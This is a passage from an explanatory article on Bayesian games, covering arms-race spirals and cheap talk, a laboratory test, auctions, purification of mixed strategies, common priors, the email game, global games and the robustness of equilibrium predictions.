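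A few aggressive types can set off an arms race only if there are enough slightly less aggressive types for the fear to spread. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with an earlier one by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which had only "greedy" states and "security seekers," with no types in between. If greedy states are rare enough in such a model, security seekers have no reason to arm. For example, if 5% of countries have a cost of 0.02 and the rest have a cost of 0.5, the first round raises the cutoff to 0.11. This is far below 0.5, so the other countries still have no reason to arm.

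The spiral also requires each country to be unsure of the other's cost. Suppose that everyone knows country 2's cost but only country 1 knows its own. With uniform costs and d = 1.2, there is a 5% chance that country 1 is a dominant-strategy type, so country 2 is willing to stay unarmed if its cost is above 0.11, which is true 89% of the time. When it is, country 1 knows this and has no reason to arm out of fear. There is then an equilibrium in which country 2 stays unarmed and country 1 arms only if it is a dominant-strategy type.

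### Can the countries talk their way out?

A country's claim to be peaceful may not reassure its rival, because every type, however aggressive, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to make that claim. Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* when they don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything.

A simple code in which low-cost countries say "hawk" and all others say "dove" does not work, because "hawk" would alert the other side and low-cost types would do better to say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is certain when the multiplier condition holds and types divide in this way at a single cost level.

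They found a less obvious code that does work. It divides types into three groups. The "very tough", who have the lowest costs, and the "normal", who have the highest, all say "dove". Only the "fairly tough" types in between say "hawk". If both countries say "hawk", neither arms. If they say different things, both arm. If both say "dove", a very tough country arms and a normal one does not.

Very tough countries say "dove" because they plan to arm anyway and want an unsuspecting rival. Normal countries say "dove" because saying "hawk" would get them into more arms races. Fairly tough countries care most about matching their rival, so they say "hawk", which lets them know exactly what the rival will do. If both sides said "dove", they would have to guess. Without the fairly tough countries, the group that says "dove" has no intermediate types to spread the fear, so normal countries can risk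 trusting each other.

Their equations can be solved for the example with uniform costs, d = 1.2 and μ = 0.05. Countries with costs below 0.21 are very tough, those from 0.21 to 0.36 are fairly tough, and the remaining 64% are normal. The outcomes are:

| Messages | Types | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doves | Both normal | Neither arms | 41% |
| Two doves | One normal, one very tough | Only the very tough one arms | 27% |
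| Two doves | Both very tough | Both arm | 4% |
| Two hawks | Both fairly tough | Neither arms | 2% |
| One of each | One fairly tough, one not | Both arm | 26% |

Talking cuts the probability that both arm from 100% to 30%. The improvement grows as μ shrinks. With μ = 0.001, neither country arms in about 85% of pairings, and Baliga and Sjöström proved that a small enough μ makes the probability of arming arbitrarily close to zero. Every type expects to do better than it would without talking.

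This occasionally ends in disaster for normal countries. In the example, one country trusts the other and ends up unarmed against an armed rival more than a quarter of the time. No code can remove this risk and still keep the peace, because dominant-strategy types would never choose a message that revealed their type.

The proof shows that talk can help, not that it will, because the game has other equilibria. In one, which always exists, both sides ignore what the other says. In a second equilibrium with informative messages, peace holds only about half the time when μ is small. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of the three kinds of behaviour. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to prevent a naval race with Germany. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval accord that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk about the Soviet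 Union and later reached arms control agreements with it. These examples illustrate the categories, but they are too few and too varied to test the model.

### A laboratory test

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the game with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, for money, against an anonymous partner, and the instructions called the two actions X and Y to keep players from thinking about weapons. The experiment used three types instead of a continuous range. In units where d was 11 and μ was 5, a player had a cost of 3 with probability 0.1, a cost of 5.1 with probability 0.4, and a high cost (9 or 8, depending on the treatment) with probability 0.5. In half the treatments, partners could send each other free-form messages before choosing.

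The cutoff rule gives the predictions. A player with a cost of 3 always arms, since 3 is below μ. That puts q at 0.1 or more, so the cutoff is at least 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.6, and players with a cost of 5.1 should arm as well. Now q is at least 0.5 and the cutoff at least 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 8. Players with a cost of 9 can therefore hold back, while the design counted on those with a cost of 8 to arm. Forty people took part in each treatment:

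| | High cost is 9 | High cost is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 22 of 40 armed | 26 of 40 armed |
| **Messages** | 3 of 40 armed | 3 of 40 armed |

Without messages, lowering the high cost from 9 to 8 raised the number of players who armed by four, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). This is weak evidence against the theory of the spiral, because a player with a cost of exactly 8 is indifferent under the rule. High-cost players holding back was therefore still an equilibrium in the treatment that was supposed to rule it out. A cost of 7 would have tested the theory better. With a cost of 9, 55% of players armed, close to the 50% that the peaceful equilibrium predicts. Khan also found that players with lower costs were more likely to arm, as a cutoff strategy implies.

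Messages had a large effect, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect was just as large where the theory did not predict a spiral as where it did, and arming fell to 7.5%, slightly below the 10% of players who were expected to have a dominant strategy. Players could write anything, including promises, so they may have been keeping those promises rather than sorting themselves into hawks and doves. The experiment supports the claim that talk reduces arming, but gives little evidence about whether it does so in the way Baliga and Sjöström describe.

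In a second set of experiments, Khan tested a later model by the same two economists, in which a third party can provoke a conflict by sending the players a message. In some treatments, more people chose the aggressive action after a third party's recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### When each player hopes the other will act

In the arms race, a country becomes more willing to arm if it expects its rival to arm, but in the plant game, a firm that expects its rival to build becomes less willing to build. Uncertainty works differently in games like the plant game because each round of reasoning partly undoes the one before.

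The University of Helsinki slides give an example with a continuous range of types. Two people each decide whether to provide something that benefits both, such as a light in a shared stairway. If at least one of them does, both get 1. Providing it costs a player c, which only that player knows. Let z be the probability that the other player provides it. A player gets 1 − c by providing it and z on average by not providing it, so a player should provide it if c is below 1 − z.

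Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If nobody expected any help, everyone with a cost below 1 would provide the light. But half of all players have costs below 1, so z would be 1/2 and the cutoff would drop to 1/2. That would make z 1/4 and raise the cutoff to 3/4, and the next step would lower it to 5/8. The changes get smaller until the cutoff settles at 2/3, where one player in three provides the light.

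If the players knew each other's costs, there would be an equilibrium with light whenever at least one player had a cost below 1. With private costs, a player whose cost is between 2/3 and 1 doesn't pay and hopes the other will. In 19% of pairings, the stairway stays dark although at least one player would have paid for the light alone. In another 11%, both pay.

### Bidding against unknown values

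Auctions are probably the most familiar use of Bayesian games. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. A bidder who offers the full value of the object gains nothing by winning, so each bidder has to decide how far below that value to bid.

Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that your rival bids half of her value. If you bid x, you win when half her value is below x, which means when her value is below 2x. For bids up to 1/2 the probability of this is 2x. If the object is worth v to you, your expected payoff is

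(v − x) × 2x.

This expected payoff is zero at x = 0, where you never win, and at x = v, where winning gains you nothing. It is highest halfway between, at x = v/2. So bidding half your value is a best response to a rival who does the same, and the two plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Peters, in *Bayesian Equilibrium*, solved the game for any number of bidders by asking whether a bidder could gain by bidding as if her value were different. If everyone follows a rule b(v), a bidder with value v who bids as if it were w wins when all N − 1 rivals have values below w, and so expects

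(v − b(w)) × wᴺ⁻¹.

In equilibrium, a bidder with value v must get her highest expected payoff by bidding b(v), not the bid b(w) for some other value w. This gives b(v) = v × (N − 1)/N. With ten bidders, each bids 90% of her value, because a low bid is much more likely to lose than it would be against fewer rivals.

Planning for the average rival is a mistake here too. With two bidders, a rival of average value bids 0.25. A bidder who values the object at 0.8 and bids just over 0.25 to beat that rival wins half the time, for an expected gain of about 0.275. Bidding 0.4 wins 80% of the time and raises the expected gain to 0.32. A bidder who values the object at 0.2 would not try to beat a bid of 0.25, but could still win 20% of the time by bidding 0.1.

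If the bidders knew each other's values, the one with the higher value would only need to bid slightly more than the other's value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 would pay about 0.3 against a rival with a value of 0.3, and about 0.6 against one with a value of 0.6. When she doesn't know her rival's value, she pays 0.4 in both cases. Her average payment when she wins is the same either way, because the rivals she beats have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.4. Her bid equals the value she expects her rival to have if she wins.

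The condition "if she wins" matters even more when a player has to consider what the other's consent implies. In another example from the University of Helsinki slides, two people each draw a slip of paper with a sum of money on it, look at their own slip, and say whether they want to swap. They swap only if both agree. Suppose the sums are £100, £200 and so on up to £1,000, all equally likely. A person with £1,000 will not agree to swap, so a person with £900 can receive at most £900 and has nothing to gain from swapping either. The same argument rules out £800, and so on down the list. In equilibrium, only people with £100 slips ever swap. A person with £300 should therefore refuse, even though the average slip is worth £550, because anyone willing to swap has only £100.

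### Where do mixed strategies come from?

In the plant game with known payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which each firm builds with probability 3/4. Many people find such equilibria implausible, partly because managers do not usually decide whether to build a plant by drawing lots. The firms also lack a reason to choose 3/4. When its rival builds with that probability, a firm does equally well by building or staying out, so it has no reason to prefer any probability, yet the equilibrium requires it to choose exactly the one that keeps its rival indifferent.

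In 1973 Harsanyi used incomplete information to explain these equilibria. He proposed that nobody's payoffs are exactly those in the table. Each firm has some small reason, unknown to its rival, to prefer one action. For example, its manager may like the town.

Add to each firm's payoff from building a private amount e, spread evenly between −A and A and independent of the other firm's. If the rival builds with probability p, building now gives 3 − 4p + e, and a firm should build if e is above 4p − 3. Both firms use the same cutoff in a symmetric equilibrium, and solving for it gives

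p = (A + 3) / (2(A + 2)).

Each firm builds with probability 0.667 if A is 1, 0.738 if A is 0.1, and 0.749 if A is 0.01. As the private reasons shrink to nothing, p approaches 3/4. No firm ever draws lots. When A is 0.1, a firm builds unless its private dislike of the town is worth more than 0.048, and it strictly prefers its choice except exactly at that cutoff. Its rival cannot see e, so it faces the same odds as if the firm did draw lots. Game theorists call this *purification* because ordinary "pure" strategies replace mixed ones.

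Harsanyi proved that purification works for the equilibria of nearly all finite games, provided that the disturbances to different players' payoffs are independent. It fails, for example, if a mixed equilibrium includes an action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, because a player who sees any chance of the worse case will avoid that action.

*Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* examines whether people who learn from experience would reach such an equilibrium, using a large population whose members have slightly different payoffs. Learning can sometimes lead to mixed equilibria in games with two or three actions per player. With three actions, though, whether an equilibrium is stable often depends on how the payoffs vary within the population, not just on how small the differences are.

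Harsanyi's purification result is that a little uncertainty about payoffs preserves every equilibrium of the original game, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model uncertainty destroys the peaceful one. They attribute the difference to the amount of uncertainty. Suppose each country is 95% sure that the other's cost of arming is between 0.4 and 0.6. At most 5% of types then have costs below 0.4, so if all types with lower costs armed, a country with a cost of 0.2 would expect to lose at most 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 by staying unarmed. This is less than its cost of arming, so the multiplier condition fails, and peace remains possible for small μ. The arms race is the only equilibrium when costs may lie anywhere over a wide range. The countries therefore need a fairly good idea of how strongly their rival prefers peace, as well as confidence that it probably does.

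### When knowing more makes a player worse off

The entrant in the first example would gain 0.18 on average by learning the monopolist's type. But learning more can leave a player in a game worse off, unlike someone deciding alone, who can always ignore the new information and act as before.

The University of Helsinki slides show this with two players and two equally likely states of the world. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L, M or R. With a small number ε set at 0.1, the payoffs in state 1, with player 1's first, are:

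| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state 2, M and R change places:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 gets 2 from L and an average of 1.5 from either M or R. If player 1 chooses T, the figures are 0.2 and 0.15. So player 2 chooses L in either case. Player 1 can predict this and chooses B, and each gets 2.

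Now suppose that player 2 learns the state, and that player 1 knows this. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 does better with R than with L in state 1, and better with M than with L in state 2, so player 2 never chooses L. Player 1 would therefore get 0 from B, and chooses T. Player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and player 2's falls from 2 to 0.3.

If player 2 had the information secretly, player 1 would still choose B, and player 2 could get 3 instead of 2. Having the information hurts player 2 only because player 1 knows about it. Player 2 would like to promise to ignore the information and choose L, but would have no reason to keep the promise once player 1 had chosen B, and player 1 knows this. Both players would be better off if player 2 could refuse the information and player 1 could see the refusal.

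In this example, the information changes what the informed player wants to do. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, found another way for information to do harm. They studied games in which players receive private signals about the economic conditions that determine their payoffs, and one player's signal is better than the other's. The better-informed player has little or no uncertainty about those conditions, but may be more uncertain about what the other player will do, because a rival who knows less can be harder to predict. In some of these games, the better-informed player earns less than the other in the only equilibrium.

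## Where do beliefs about types come from, and how much depends on them?

In the examples so far, the probabilities were given, such as a 20% chance that a rival has low costs. Harsanyi's method requires such probabilities for every type, and game theorists usually assume that they all come from one prior known to everyone. They have argued for decades about whether that assumption is reasonable. They have also found games in which the right action depends on beliefs about beliefs at such high levels that nobody could realistically observe them.

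### From a type to a hierarchy of beliefs

A player's *belief hierarchy* is the full sequence of its first-order, second-order and higher beliefs. In the plant game with correlated costs, the prior determined each type's complete hierarchy. For example, a high-cost A believes that B has low costs with probability 0.2. It also believes that a low-cost B would assign probability 3/4 to A having low costs, while a high-cost B would assign probability 1/3.

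The third level follows from these two because A puts the chance that B has low costs at 0.6 if A's own costs are low and at 0.2 if they are high. A high-cost A believes there is a 0.2 chance that it faces a low-cost B, who thinks A's estimate is 0.6 with probability 3/4 and 0.2 with probability 1/4. It believes there is a 0.8 chance that it faces a high-cost B, who gives those two estimates probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

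Averaging over the third level, a high-cost A expects B to guess that A's estimate is about 0.37, when it is really 0.2.

The first and second levels agree, since both give a total probability of 0.2 to B's having low costs. A hierarchy is *coherent* if all its levels agree in this way. Every type produces a coherent hierarchy, but it is less obvious that every coherent hierarchy belongs to some type. If some didn't, Harsanyi's method would leave out some possible states of mind.

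In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that types can describe players' hierarchies of beliefs without losing any information. They considered all the hierarchies that are coherent and in which coherence is itself common knowledge. Under mild mathematical conditions, each of these corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over payoffs and the other players' hierarchies. A type's belief is also a distribution over payoffs and the others' types, so the hierarchies can themselves serve as types. The set of all of them is the *universal type space*. An analyst who uses only a short list of types does lose generality, because the players then treat it as common knowledge that nobody holds any other beliefs.

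A type can contain more than its hierarchy of beliefs. The course notes *Bayesian Games* show this in a game with two equally likely states. Player 1 can take a certain payoff of 0.6, or bet that player 2 will choose L in the first state or R in the second. The bet gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and player 2 always gets 0. If each player has only one type, player 2's choice cannot depend on the state, so the bet succeeds half the time and player 1 takes the certain payoff.

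Now suppose each player privately sees a red or a blue card. Each colour is equally likely, and neither card alone gives information about the state. But the first state has probability 2/3 if the colours match, and the second has probability 2/3 if they differ. Everyone still believes that the states are equally likely, and everyone knows this, so the hierarchies have not changed. But if player 2 chooses L with a red card and R with a blue one, a player 1 with a red card wins the bet with probability 2/3 and should take it. Bayesian Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on how the analyst describes the types, even when the hierarchies are identical.

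### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi argued that players should start from the same prior. According to *Lecture 13* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), his reason was that differences in what players know should come from an objective process that gives them different information, not from different initial beliefs. On this view, if one firm thinks a rival probably has low costs and another disagrees, one of them must have seen something the other has not.

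In 1976 Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

Suppose players A and B share a prior, and it is common knowledge that A's probability for an event is a and B's is b. Then it is also common knowledge that the true combination of types lies in some set where every type of A assigns the event probability a and every type of B assigns it probability b. The prior probability of the event, given that set, is an average of the probabilities assigned by A's types, so it equals a. It is also an average of the probabilities assigned by B's types, so it equals b. Therefore, a = b.

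Private disagreement is still possible. In the plant game, a high-cost A gives probability 0.8 to the event that both firms have the same costs, while a high-cost B gives it 2/3. Neither knows the other's number, because each is unsure of the other's type. If A announces "0.8", B can work out that A has high costs, since a low-cost A would have said 0.6. B then knows whether the costs are the same, and A learns this too once B announces its new probability.

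A common prior also limits trade. In an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, two people share a prior about an object's value. One person cannot expect the value to be above some price after every signal she might get while the other expects it to be below that price after every signal he might get. Each person's expectations, averaged over the signals, must equal the same prior expectation, which cannot be both above and below the price.

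### Beliefs that no common prior fits

Now suppose firm A thinks the two firms' costs are unrelated, and firm B thinks they tend to be similar. A puts the chance that B has low costs at 1/2, whatever A's own costs are. A low-cost B puts the chance that A has low costs at 2/3, and a high-cost B puts it at 1/3.

No common prior can produce both firms' beliefs, though neither firm's beliefs are odd on their own. Let x be the prior probability that both firms have low costs. Given A's beliefs, "A low, B high" must also have probability x. A high-cost B thinks a high-cost A is twice as likely as a low-cost one, so "both high" has probability 2x. Given A's beliefs, "A high, B low" must then also have probability 2x. But a low-cost B thinks "both low" is twice as likely as "A high, B low", so x would have to equal 4x.

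Hellman and Samet (2012) give a general form of this test in *How common are common priors?*. Harsanyi had already used a version of it. The test involves multiplying the ratios of probabilities along a route from one combination of types to another, where each step changes what one player doesn't know. When all the probabilities are positive, a common prior exists only if every route between the same two combinations gives the same product. A route that returns to its start must therefore give 1, but the route above gives 4.

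Firms with such beliefs would both accept certain bets. Suppose that A pays B 1 if their costs match, and B pays A 1.5 if they differ. A thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and expects to gain 1/4. B thinks the costs will match with probability 2/3 and expects to gain 2/3 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/6. Both types of each firm would accept the bet, even if this were common knowledge. This could not happen with a common prior, because one firm's average gain would be the other's average loss.

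### Should players share a prior?

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. Most of them use Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, in which each person has a utility function and a set of probabilities, and neither has to match anyone else's. Morris also discussed an argument from Aumann's theorem, which implies that people with common priors could not keep disagreeing in public after hearing each other out. People do keep disagreeing in this way, which is good evidence that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false. The false assumption might be that people update by Bayes' rule, rather than that they have common priors.

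The economist Faruk Gul objected that the common prior assumption may not mean anything. In 1987, Aumann had used a model with a common prior to argue that anyone with a Bayesian view of the world must accept a form of equilibrium. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul considered two readings of that model. In the first, the players have only their current hierarchies of beliefs, and the prior is a device for writing them down. Nobody ever held the prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for the players to share it. In the second, which Gul called "distinctively non-Bayesian", the prior describes beliefs that the players really held at an earlier stage.

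Aumann replied to Gul in the same volume of *Econometrica*. Another answer to Gul is to state the assumption without mentioning an earlier stage. Several theorists have done this using only the players' current beliefs, including Bonanno and Nehring (1996) in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*. For a finite set of types, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that the players commonly know to be favourable to each of them. On this account, whatever happened in the past, the firms above lack a common prior because they would both take the bet on matching costs.

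This explains what the common-prior assumption means but does not justify it. In 2016, the economist Hedoin regarded Aumann's defence as purely formal and proposed instead to explain common priors by people's ability to assume that others reason as they do.

### How rare are consistent beliefs?

Hellman and Samet showed that when two players have at least two types each, and finitely many in all, very few of the beliefs they might hold could come from a common prior. These consistent beliefs form a *nowhere dense* set, which means that any range of possible beliefs, however narrow, contains a smaller range in which none are consistent.

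A common prior can produce only a small fraction of the players' possible interim beliefs, because it has fewer free numbers than those beliefs do. If two players have two types each, their interim beliefs consist of four free numbers, one for each type. A prior assigns probabilities to the four pairs of types, and these must add up to 1, so only three are free. With ten types each, the beliefs have 180 free numbers and the prior has 99.

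The problem does not arise if the types cannot be linked in a loop. If everyone knows that a high-cost A never faces a low-cost B, for example, three combinations remain and any beliefs about them fit a common prior. Any beliefs also fit a common prior in a two-player game where only one player has private information, as in the entry game, because only the uninformed player is uncertain about the other's type.

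The result shows that a common prior is a real restriction, which would almost never hold by accident. It does not show that actual people's beliefs are inconsistent with one. If two firms learn from the same industry statistics and each then sees its own costs, their beliefs will be consistent with a common prior because they started from the same information.

The common-prior restriction may be impossible to detect. Beliefs consistent with a common prior are rare when the list of types is fixed, but an analyst can often add types. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, note that finite models with a common prior can match any hierarchy of beliefs as closely as one likes, up to any finite level. Someone who could ask the players about only the first hundred levels could not rule out a common prior.

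### Playing without a common prior

An analyst can look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium without a common prior, because the definition compares interim expected payoffs, which require only each type's own beliefs. With the payoffs from before, the two firms that disagree about whether costs are related still have an equilibrium in which A always builds and B builds only if its costs are low. A high-cost A expects 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1 from building, and a high-cost B stays out because A is sure to build.

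With finitely many types, an equilibrium always exists, by the same argument that treats each type as a separate agent. With infinitely many types, one may not exist. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, proved that an equilibrium exists for a broad class of games if the players' beliefs satisfy a condition called absolute continuity. The condition requires a single reference distribution, under which the players' types and the unknown payoffs are independent of one another, such that every type assigns probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the reference distribution. In one of their examples, each player believes that the other's type is normally distributed around its own. The two players must assume the same variance for a common prior to exist, but not for absolute continuity to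 hold.

Kojevnikov and Song's proof turns differences in belief into differences in payoff. A low-cost B believes that A has low costs with probability 2/3 and high costs with probability 1/3. It would act the same way if it thought the two equally likely but had its payoffs multiplied by 4/3 against the low-cost A and by 2/3 against the high-cost one. Adjusting every type's payoffs in this way lets the reference distribution act as a common prior, so existing theorems apply. The condition excludes some cases. Kojevnikov and Song cite an example by Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier of a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when its types are the whole universal type space.

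*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* looks for results that hold however players' priors differ. It follows Morris in rejecting the criticism, sometimes made, that "anything can happen" once players have different priors.

Experience might also bring different priors together. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, studied players who do not know how types are distributed and start with different beliefs about it. The players repeat the same game with new types each round, and after each round everyone sees all the types and updates by Bayes' rule. Tao and Xu proved that, under conditions that make the equilibrium unique, play converges to the equilibrium for the true distribution, and they calculated how fast.

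Suppose 30% of rivals have low costs, and two firms start with different beliefs about that share. The first firm begins as if it had already seen two rivals, one of them with low costs, so its initial estimate is 50%. The second begins as if it had seen ten, eight of them with low costs, so its estimate is 80%. After 100 rounds, 30 of them against low-cost rivals, the estimates are about 30% and 35%. After 1,000 rounds, 300 of them against low-cost rivals, they differ by half a percentage point.

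This supports Harsanyi's view that shared evidence leads to shared probabilities, but under favourable conditions. The players see every type after each round, whereas a real firm might never learn its rival's costs. They also care only about the current round, know each other's opinions and attitudes to risk, and start with the right general form for the distribution. Learning over repeated rounds doesn't help players who meet only once.

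### The email game

Even players who agree on a prior may have to consider high levels of belief. The best-known example comes from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), and the course notes *Bayesian Games* give a version with convenient numbers.

Two allies must each decide whether to attack. An ally who does not attack gets 0. In good conditions, each gets 0.4 if both attack, but one who attacks alone gets −0.6. In bad conditions, these payoffs are −0.4 and −1.4, so nobody should attack. If both allies commonly know that conditions are good, there is an equilibrium in which both attack, and another in which neither does. An ally who thinks the other will attack with probability q expects

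0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6

from attacking, and so should attack only if q is at least 0.6.

Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. If they are good, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's. Player 2's computer confirms receipt, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and received, and makes a decision.

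The argument starts with types that certainly won't attack and spreads from there.

1. If conditions are bad, player 1 knows it and does not attack.
2. Suppose player 2 has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, which had probability 1/2, or they are good and the first message was lost, which had probability 1/4. So player 2 thinks conditions are bad with probability 2/3. Even if player 1 attacks whenever conditions are good, attacking would give player 2 an average of 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8. Player 2 does not attack.
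3. Suppose player 1 knows that conditions are good but has received no confirmation. Either the first message was lost, which had probability 1/4, or the reply was, which had probability 1/8. Player 1 therefore thinks with probability 2/3 that player 2 has received nothing and will not attack. This makes q at most 1/3, below the 0.6 required, so player 1 does not attack.
4. Suppose player 2 has received one message and no answer to its reply. The reply was lost with probability 2/3, in which case player 1 is in the position just described and does not attack. So player 2 does not attack either.

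The same reasoning applies however many messages have arrived, so neither ally ever attacks. This is true even after a hundred confirmations, when both know that conditions are good, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

Making the network reliable does not help either. If messages are lost with probability ε, a player waiting for an answer assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to its own last message having been lost. At ε = 0.001, the computers send an average of a thousand messages when conditions are good, but this probability is still just over 1/2. That keeps q below 0.6, so the induction still works. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, it works for any small chance of loss, provided that a player loses more from a failed attack than it gains from a successful one.

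The confirmations prevent the players from coordinating. Suppose the computers sent only the first message, with the same 0.001 chance of loss. Player 1 could then attack whenever conditions were good, expecting player 2 to join in with probability 0.999, and player 2 could attack whenever the message arrived. These strategies form an equilibrium, and when conditions are good, the players fail to attack together only one time in a thousand. With confirmations, one player always fails to receive one, and that player has a reason to hold back.

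The conclusion also depends on what happens at the far end of the chain. The course notes replace the bad conditions with excellent ones, in which an ally gains 1.2 from a joint attack and 0.2 even from attacking alone. Player 1 then always attacks in excellent conditions. With half the messages lost, a player 2 who receives nothing believes conditions are excellent with probability 2/3, which is above 0.6, and so attacks too. The same reasoning now makes every type attack. After many messages, the players know that conditions are merely good, just as in the original version, but they now attack where before they did not.

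This is the same kind of contagion as in the arms race, except that it spreads through types that differ only in what they know about each other's knowledge. *Faulty Communication* found that it still occurs when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups that meet publicly but never all together. But it requires people to follow the induction through many steps, which real people may not do.

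### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that slight uncertainty about payoffs can have a similar effect without any messages. In their *global games*, the gain θ from a joint attack could be any number in a wide range, a lone attacker gets θ − 1, and each player sees θ with a small private error. A player who sees a value below 0 never attacks, and one who sees a value above 1 always does. A player who sees a value just above 0 thinks the other is about equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value. That leaves about an even chance that the other won't attack, so attacking is a mistake. This in turn rules out attacking at slightly higher values, and so on upwards, while the same reasoning rules out not attacking from 1 downwards. The two meet at 1/2, where a player who thinks the other equally likely to attack or not is indifferent. So players attack if they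 see more than 1/2 and don't if they see less. If θ were known exactly, both players attacking and neither attacking would each be an equilibrium for any value between 0 and 1.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found in 2000 that the cutoff moves if the players also share a public forecast of θ, so the earlier result may not settle which equilibrium players should expect. A sufficiently pessimistic forecast can push the cutoff close to 1, and a sufficiently optimistic one can push it close to 0, even when the private observations are far more accurate. The forecast has so much influence because each player knows that the other has seen it.

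### Any reasonable action can become the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that such examples are typical. Their theorem is about *rationalizable* actions, the ones left after repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best response to any belief about the actions that remain. Any action that a type takes in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, and other actions often are too.

The theorem applies to any type from a finite model and any action that is rationalizable for that type. For any finite number of belief levels and any degree of closeness, there is another type whose beliefs are that close to the original type's at those levels, but for which the action is the only rationalizable one. The same action is also the only rationalizable one for every type close enough to the new type.

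The theorem needs a *richness* condition, which requires that for every action of every player, some possible payoffs make that action strictly better than any other, whatever the other players do. In the attack game, staying put is strictly better in bad conditions and attacking is strictly better in excellent ones, regardless of what others do. Those payoffs can be very unlikely, and everyone may know that they are not the true ones, but they cannot be ruled out at every level of the players' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

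In the plant game, suppose A is certain that both firms have high costs, certain that B is certain of this, certain that B is certain that A is certain of it, and so on for a hundred levels. The chain ends with an imagined firm that is certain its rival has low costs. If that rival is B, the imagined A stays out, so the B that expects to face it builds, the A that expects to face that B stays out, and so on back to the real A, which stays out. If the rival is A, the imagined B stays out, so every A in the chain builds, including the real one. An analyst who knew everything about the first ninety levels still could not tell which case applied.

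The general proof builds similar chains, starting with types for which some action is best whatever happens. Then, for an action that is the only best response to some belief about what others will do, it constructs a type that holds this belief because it expects to meet starting types whose actions match it. These new types can then serve as the opponents for the next level.

This limits what analysts can predict. Game theorists often choose among several equilibria with an extra rule, such as picking the one that all players prefer. In the attack game with good conditions, that rule predicts an attack, but the true situation might be a global game in which players who see θ near 0.4 never attack. A rule that favours the less risky action predicts no attack, but an optimistic public forecast could make that prediction wrong. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that, if an analyst can observe only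 finitely many levels of belief, a prediction from any such rule is reliable only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the analyst could have made it without the rule.

Predictions are more robust where only one action is rationalizable, because small changes in beliefs leave that action unchanged. In the arms race with uniform costs and d = 1.2, nine rounds of reasoning led every type to arm. That prediction depends on a limited number of levels of belief, so the countries' beliefs at much higher levels do not affect it. Under the richness condition, the types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set in the universal type space, so every type with several lies on the boundary of that set. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that such types need not be rare in the ordinary sense.

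Weinstein and Yildiz's later paper, *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extended the result to games played over time. They proved that for any feasible payoffs in a repeated game that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself, the players' beliefs can be altered slightly so that those payoffs are the only rationalizable ones. This holds even when the players with altered beliefs still think it is common knowledge that they are repeating the same game.

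### How close is close enough?

One can resist these conclusions by questioning the richness condition. Penta (2013) objected that it drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs at once, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For example, two bidders may be unsure of each other's values even though it is common knowledge that both prefer to pay less.

*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) shows that a narrower doubt can even sharpen a prediction. Suppose two players know the payoffs but are unsure whether one will see the other's move before choosing. An analyst can then safely limit the prediction to two actions for each player: the one they would choose if the other player were sure to see it and respond, and the best response to the other player's equivalent choice. In the attack game with good conditions, both actions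 are "attack". Wang also cites research showing that doubts about whether everyone is rational can sharpen predictions too.

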